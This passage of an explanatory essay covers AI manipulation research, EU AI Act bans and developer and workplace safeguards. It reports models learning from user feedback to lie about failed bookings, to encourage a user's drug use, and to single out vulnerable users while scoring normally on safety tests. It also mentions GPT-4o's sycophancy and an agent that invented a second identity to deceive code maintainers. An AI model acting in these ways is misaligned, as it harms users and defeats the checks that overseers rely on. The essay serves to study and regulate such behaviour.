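| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the adviser with a hidden aim, but the gap is wide in both sets of figures. Part of the gap comes from the loss of good advice, since the neutral adviser led nearly a third of people to the best purchase.

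The tactics may even have made the hidden aim easier to spot. After the purchase decisions, 28.9% of participants whose adviser used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the aim. The trial had no human salesperson for comparison, so it can't show that AI manipulates better than people do. It does suggest that a company could steer its customers without the added cost of hiring anyone who understands manipulation.

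Shen and colleagues studied the same question with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as money, work or relationships. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or getting them to spend more. In others the hidden aim was benign, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline. A control group talked to a version with no hidden aim.

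Beliefs moved about 10 points towards the harmful aims on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of only 1.4 points in the control group. They did not move significantly towards the benign aims. The researchers conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they explain the difference by noting that many people already agreed with the benign statements and had little room to move. An AI may therefore be no more persuasive when it promotes a harmful view than when it promotes a good one, and may simply have more people left to convince.

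People's beliefs also moved a lot for reasons unrelated to the hidden aims. Across all groups, including the controls, ratings moved up or down by an average of nearly 16 points. A 10-point effect is substantial for a short conversation, but it would be hard to detect in any one person.

### Learning to manipulate from users' approval

In all these experiments, someone gave the model its aim. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate people even when its developer only wants users to be satisfied.

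The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

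Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and rewarded good news. When users wanted support for a harmful plan, it learned to encourage them. In one example from *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), the model told a man with a methamphetamine addiction that he needed a small dose to get through the working week.

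Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers ran versions in which only 2% did. These users' profiles portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The reason is visible in what the training maximised:

average approval = 0.98 × approval from ordinary users + 0.02 × approval from vulnerable users.

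The model scores highest by telling vulnerable users from the rest and giving each group what it rewards. Treating everyone badly would lose far more approval than it gained, while treating everyone well would miss the approval that vulnerable users give to bad treatment. The model doesn't need an obvious label to tell the groups apart, since the results held when the profiles did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

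This selectiveness also makes the problem harder to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of booking, for example by remarking that subtitles at a film festival can be tiring. This is closer to subconscious influence than to trickery, and users would find it harder to detect.

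The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. But research from 2024 by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with real people. Training a model on human ratings made it better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

A related fault appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too sycophantic, praising bad ideas and endorsing users' doubts and anger. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out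 vulnerable users, so the episode is better evidence that training on user feedback can encourage this kind of behaviour than that models learn to target them.

Users with no special access can exploit the process too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback can teach a model false information, which it then repeats to everyone.

### What a model can infer about one person

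To single out vulnerable people, a system has to learn something about them, and language models are good at this. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as their location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the same work. Some clues were indirect, such as a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers use in Melbourne. The researchers checked the guesses against answers from people who had studied the same profiles, and some of those answers may also have been wrong.

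Staab's team also tested a chatbot that steered friendly conversations towards personal details without asking for them directly. It guessed these details correctly about 60% of the time, although the users were again simulated. Newer models probably do better, and people tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

Models can use such guesses about a user without stating them. According to the Behavioural Insights Team (2025), there is emerging evidence that models adjust their behaviour to what they perceive about the user, and some vary their refusals of dangerous requests depending on who seems to be asking.

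*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which understands someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could tailor its arguments to them and gradually shift what they want. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and experiments have given mixed results on how much tailoring helps. In the levers study, three methods of personalisation each added less than one point. Shen and colleagues gave their model each person's background, personality and moral values, and found no significant benefit. But in Rahman and colleagues' study of investment advice, personal details made people much more likely to change their minds.

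The type of decision may explain the difference. Someone's income and household directly affect which investment suits them, but they are less useful to an AI arguing about a government policy. Models may also adapt so well to what people write during a conversation that a separate profile adds little.

Personal information can also raise the success rate by helping a manipulator choose whom to approach. Suppose the €20 email succeeds once in 1,000 attempts because 2% of recipients fall for it one time in 20 and the rest never do. A fraudster who could pick out the 2% would expect €250 from each email, even though the email was no more convincing than before. He wouldn't need to be very accurate. If his software found only half of the vulnerable people and wrongly picked 2% of everyone else, about a third of the people he wrote to would be vulnerable, and each email would bring in about €84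 on average.

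## Which of the three can laws and safeguards reach?

To stop manipulation, someone has to detect it, prove it and have the power to end it. Victims of fraud and threats often can't find the offender. The company responsible for subconscious influence is often easy to find, but no one accuses it because the influence goes unnoticed.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the law that deals most directly with AI manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

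The first condition is that someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore applies to both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

The second condition is that the technique must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the wider wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The European Commission says it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned such techniques from feedback. A chatbot's accidental errors usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

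Third, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour or aim to do so. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Authorities need to show only that this is likely, and they normally judge it by the effect on an average member of the affected group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider a particular individual instead.

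The last condition is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the target. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is and how many people it affects, but says that the effect on each individual must be significant. A design that cost ten million shoppers €3 each would therefore probably fall outside the ban, despite a total loss of €30 million.

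A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose age, disability or social or economic position makes them easier to exploit. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic position under this ban, although exploiting it may break the first ban.

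The toy's rewards are overt inducements, which fit the companion ban better than the main one. A clerk who gives in to a threat has made an informed decision, because she knows what will happen if she refuses. But the Act's preamble mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, and the Commission includes "a degree of coercion" in its account of distorted behaviour. An authority could therefore argue that Article 5(1)(a) covers pressure, but it would have to stretch the words "informed decision", which the companion ban doesn't contain.

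Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

### The position in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and to postpone its rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. The amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, as the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* states, so both manipulation bans still apply. It also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

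These additions matter for blackmail with fake sexual images because they apply to the software that makes the images, before anyone makes a threat. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a general image generator breaks the rules if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A person who uses a lawful tool to make such images also breaks the rules and may face criminal charges.

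Providers of older generative systems must now also mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Such marks could help a bank or video service detect a deepfake without relying on the target to notice, but a fraudster can use software that doesn't add them.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators, all concerning sexualised images rather than manipulation. No authority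 seems to have announced a fine under the manipulation bans so far.

### What counts as "subliminal"?

The Act doesn't define "subliminal", so how much subconscious influence the word covers depends on the definition chosen. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper funded by Huawei, compares two definitions. Under the narrow one, a technique is subliminal if people are unaware of the stimulus itself, such as a word that flashes past too quickly to read. Under the broad one, a technique is subliminal if people will probably remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works or its effect on their decisions.

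The researchers prefer the broad definition because words flashed too briefly to notice have weak effects, and most of the influences people worry about use things they can see. For example, Uber has told drivers about to stop work that they were $6 short of earning $40. The drivers could read the message, but may not have noticed that an arbitrary target made stopping feel like a loss.

One objection to the broad definition is that it covers far too much, since few people know exactly how a good advertisement works on them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a technique counts as subliminal only if it predictably produces this unawareness, and that the Act bans it only if it also distorts behaviour harmfully. The reply is sound, but the word "subliminal" still excludes little, so what the Act bans depends mostly on the tests of distortion and harm.

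The Commission's description of subliminal techniques is close to the broad definition. Its examples include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. On that reading, an AI summary that mentions the missing purchase order only in its last line could count as subliminal, even though every word is on the clerk's screen.

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) doubts that any definition can draw a clear line, because what people consciously perceive varies from person to person and changes when someone is tired or hungry. A rule based on the average person gives less protection to those who notice less, but a rule based on each individual could punish a company for a lapse of attention it did not cause. Another practical difficulty is that a hidden message is arguably no longer subliminal once a viewer has spotted it.

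Cohen's main criticism is that the Act protects fixed groups, while machine learning can find weaknesses in anyone. The criticism concerns an early draft, and the final text partly addresses it by banning manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission's willingness to consider particular individuals also helps. But the companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities still relies on fixed groups, and it remains hard to prove that a system caused a particular decision.

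Cohen suggests instead targeting AI that secretly changes people's behaviour by exploiting weaknesses inferred from their personal data. People could still choose an app that nudges them to drink less, and shops could still arrange their shelves. The rule would be clearer, but it would miss a system that tests a thousand layouts on everybody and keeps the most effective one. In several experiments on political persuasion, personal data added little to an AI's influence, so the gap could be large.

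Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the Act cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour. This would close a gap, because a system could change what someone wants today and affect what they do only years later. But it would make proof even harder.

### Proving a hidden influence

Suppose a regulator obtains a software company's records. They show that clerks approve 90% of invoices without a purchase order when the summary is slanted, and 80% when it is neutral. If the slant never puts anyone off approving, the share of approvals it caused is

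(0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 ≈ 11%.

The records could prove that the slant raises approvals overall, but any particular clerk who approved an invoice would probably have approved it anyway. A victim could show that the slant more likely than not changed one clerk's decision only if it had more than doubled the approval rate. Hidden influence is therefore easier for a regulator to prove than for a victim, provided the regulator can demand the records.

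Some influences are that strong. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an AI agent nearly tripled the share of people who chose a promoted book. By the same calculation, the agent caused about 63% of those choices, but buying an e-book rarely causes significant harm.

Lawmakers can avoid the need to prove an effect by banning a specific design. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the EU's media rules prohibit subliminal techniques in commercial communications. That ban applies without proof of harm. Since 2014, EU consumers have been able to reclaim an extra charge that a seller added through a pre-ticked box, without showing that the box influenced them.

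### Fraud and blackmail

Trickery and threats are easier to prosecute because much older laws cover them. In England, fraud includes dishonestly making a false statement to gain something or cause a loss, even if nobody believes it. Blackmail, an unwarranted demand backed by menaces, carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Neither offence requires proof that the victim's decision changed or that the harm was significant.

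Threats also tend to leave evidence. Sunstein writes in *Manipulation* that coercion is "usually transparent and blunt", and a ransom note has to state its terms to work. A lie about a new bank account leaves an email and a payment record. Guilt-tripping and nagging, however, are seldom crimes, so criminal law covers only the severe end of overt manipulation. But EU consumer law prohibits aggressive commercial practices, including harassment and undue influence, and might apply to a companion app that makes users feel guilty for cancelling a subscription.

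These criminal laws depend on the police finding the offender. Someone who runs a scam from abroad and takes payment in cryptocurrency may never be tried, even if the evidence is clear. AI agents add another difficulty because they can't stand trial. When Mythos 5 invented a second identity to get malicious code accepted, no person had decided to deceive the maintainers. The EU's ban suits such cases better because it doesn't require intent, but enforcing it still requires a company within regulators' reach and proof of likely harm.

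Rules for banks can help even when the offender has disappeared. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule doesn't cover large companies or transfers abroad, so it would not have helped Arup.

### A right not to be manipulated

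The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. In a 2022 paper, *Manipulation as Theft*, he compared some manipulators to thieves because they take people's money or time without real consent. He considered the moral right easier to defend than a general legal one, which could be vague and too broad. He therefore suggested starting with bans on particular practices, including some that may not count as fraud.

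His book gives the example of a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Lawmakers can ban this without a theory of manipulation. Since May 2025, a US rule has required hotels and sellers of event tickets to include compulsory fees in the prices they advertise.

Critics of broader bans argue that if nobody can say in advance what counts as manipulation, companies can't know how to comply and regulators can punish whomever they dislike. They also object that a definition wide enough to cover clever manipulators may also cover advertising, fundraising and health campaigns that use emotion. Cohen shares some of this concern and warns that a badly drafted ban could lead smaller firms to abandon useful products.

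Defenders can reply that courts already apply open-ended terms such as "misleading" and "undue influence", which become clearer as cases accumulate. The EU's ban also has limits that protect ordinary persuasion. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. It also says a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking would be lawful, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

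The reply is convincing on the second objection but less so on the first. The harm requirement protects most honest persuaders, but it also allows many small harms and leaves companies to guess what "significant" means. Specific bans on hidden fees or pre-ticked boxes are clearer, but a system that searches for effective designs may find one that isn't banned. Combining specific bans with a general rule for severe cases would cover more than either alone, although the general rule would still be hard to apply.

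### What developers promise

Developers can prevent some manipulation that would never reach a court, because they decide how a model behaves and can inspect its conversations. Some of their rules require extra precautions once a model has a certain capability, and others set out how the model should treat people.

Google DeepMind has a threshold of the first kind. King describes it as an exploratory level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It concerns how effectively a model influences people in direct conversation, so it could cover both a chatbot that lies persuasively and one that exerts pressure. It doesn't cover a slanted feed, a preselected button, or a model that often makes users feel guilty but rarely changes what they do. The company plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

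OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, in 2023, had tracked it as one of four dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. This makes some sense, since a high score on a persuasion test may reflect good arguments. But a large rise in a model's persuasive ability is no longer enough to trigger safeguards under the framework.

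OpenAI sets out rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "human agency". Honesty applies most directly to trickery, while human agency is relevant to hidden steering and pressure. OpenAI relies more on the model's judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation. This could help with tactics nobody anticipated, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has broken a rule.

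Anthropic's rules for Claude address all three kinds of influence more explicitly. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude must not create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and must not use bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build products on Claude may not turn it against their users through false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats. The constitution also gives a warning sign of manipulation, which is that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone. This test works best for hidden influence, because a model could nag someone and be comfortable admitting it.

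These rules address a model's tendency to manipulate, but they can't guarantee its behaviour. Mythos 5 deceived the software maintainers even though Anthropic trains its models to be honest. The rules also don't bind a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model, or a company whose feed uses no chatbot.

### Checks inside an organisation

An organisation can protect its staff without identifying the manipulator or proving anything in court. Different checks work against each of the three attempts to get the €38,000 invoice approved.

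| Check | Forged email from the director | Slanted summary | Real manager's pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call back on a known number | Exposes the impostor | No effect | No effect, since the manager confirms the request |
| Second approver who reads the documents | Can catch it | Can catch it | Helps if the manager has no leverage over the second person |
| Safe way to report pressure | Little effect | Little effect | Gives the clerk an alternative to complying |

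If the firm requires a call-back for every change of bank details, the clerk can make one without seeming suspicious of her director. The call must go to a number from the firm's own records.

Two-person approval depends on how independent the second person is. Suppose each approver misses a missing purchase order 20% of the time. If they check separately, both will miss it in only

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

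of cases. If they read the same AI summary and overlook the same things, the figure stays at 20%. The second approver should therefore see the original documents first.

A second approver also makes threats less useful, since frightening the clerk is no longer enough to release the money. An extortionist can pressure both people, as the Northern Bank gang did, but this requires more leverage and creates more chances of being caught.

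Safe reporting changes what a victim loses by refusing. For the clerk whose blackmailer knew about her job interviews, refusing had an expected cost of €6,000 and complying €4,000. Suppose her firm promises not to dismiss anyone for what a blackmailer reveals, and exposure would now cost her only €5,000 in lost promotion. With the same 30% chance of exposure, refusing has an expected cost of

0.30 × €5,000 = €1,500,

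so she has good reason to report the threat. The promise works only if staff believe it, and reports must go to someone other than the manager applying the pressure. Where an AI agent assigns shifts, staff also need a person who can overrule it. None of this is enough if the threat is to hurt the clerk's son, when she needs the police.

Subconscious influence needs a different check, because the clerk won't report what she hasn't noticed. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. A firm could add test invoices without purchase orders to the batch and count how many get through. If fewer get through when "approve" is no longer preselected, the firm can change the approval screen without having to prove that anyone meant to manipulate its staff.
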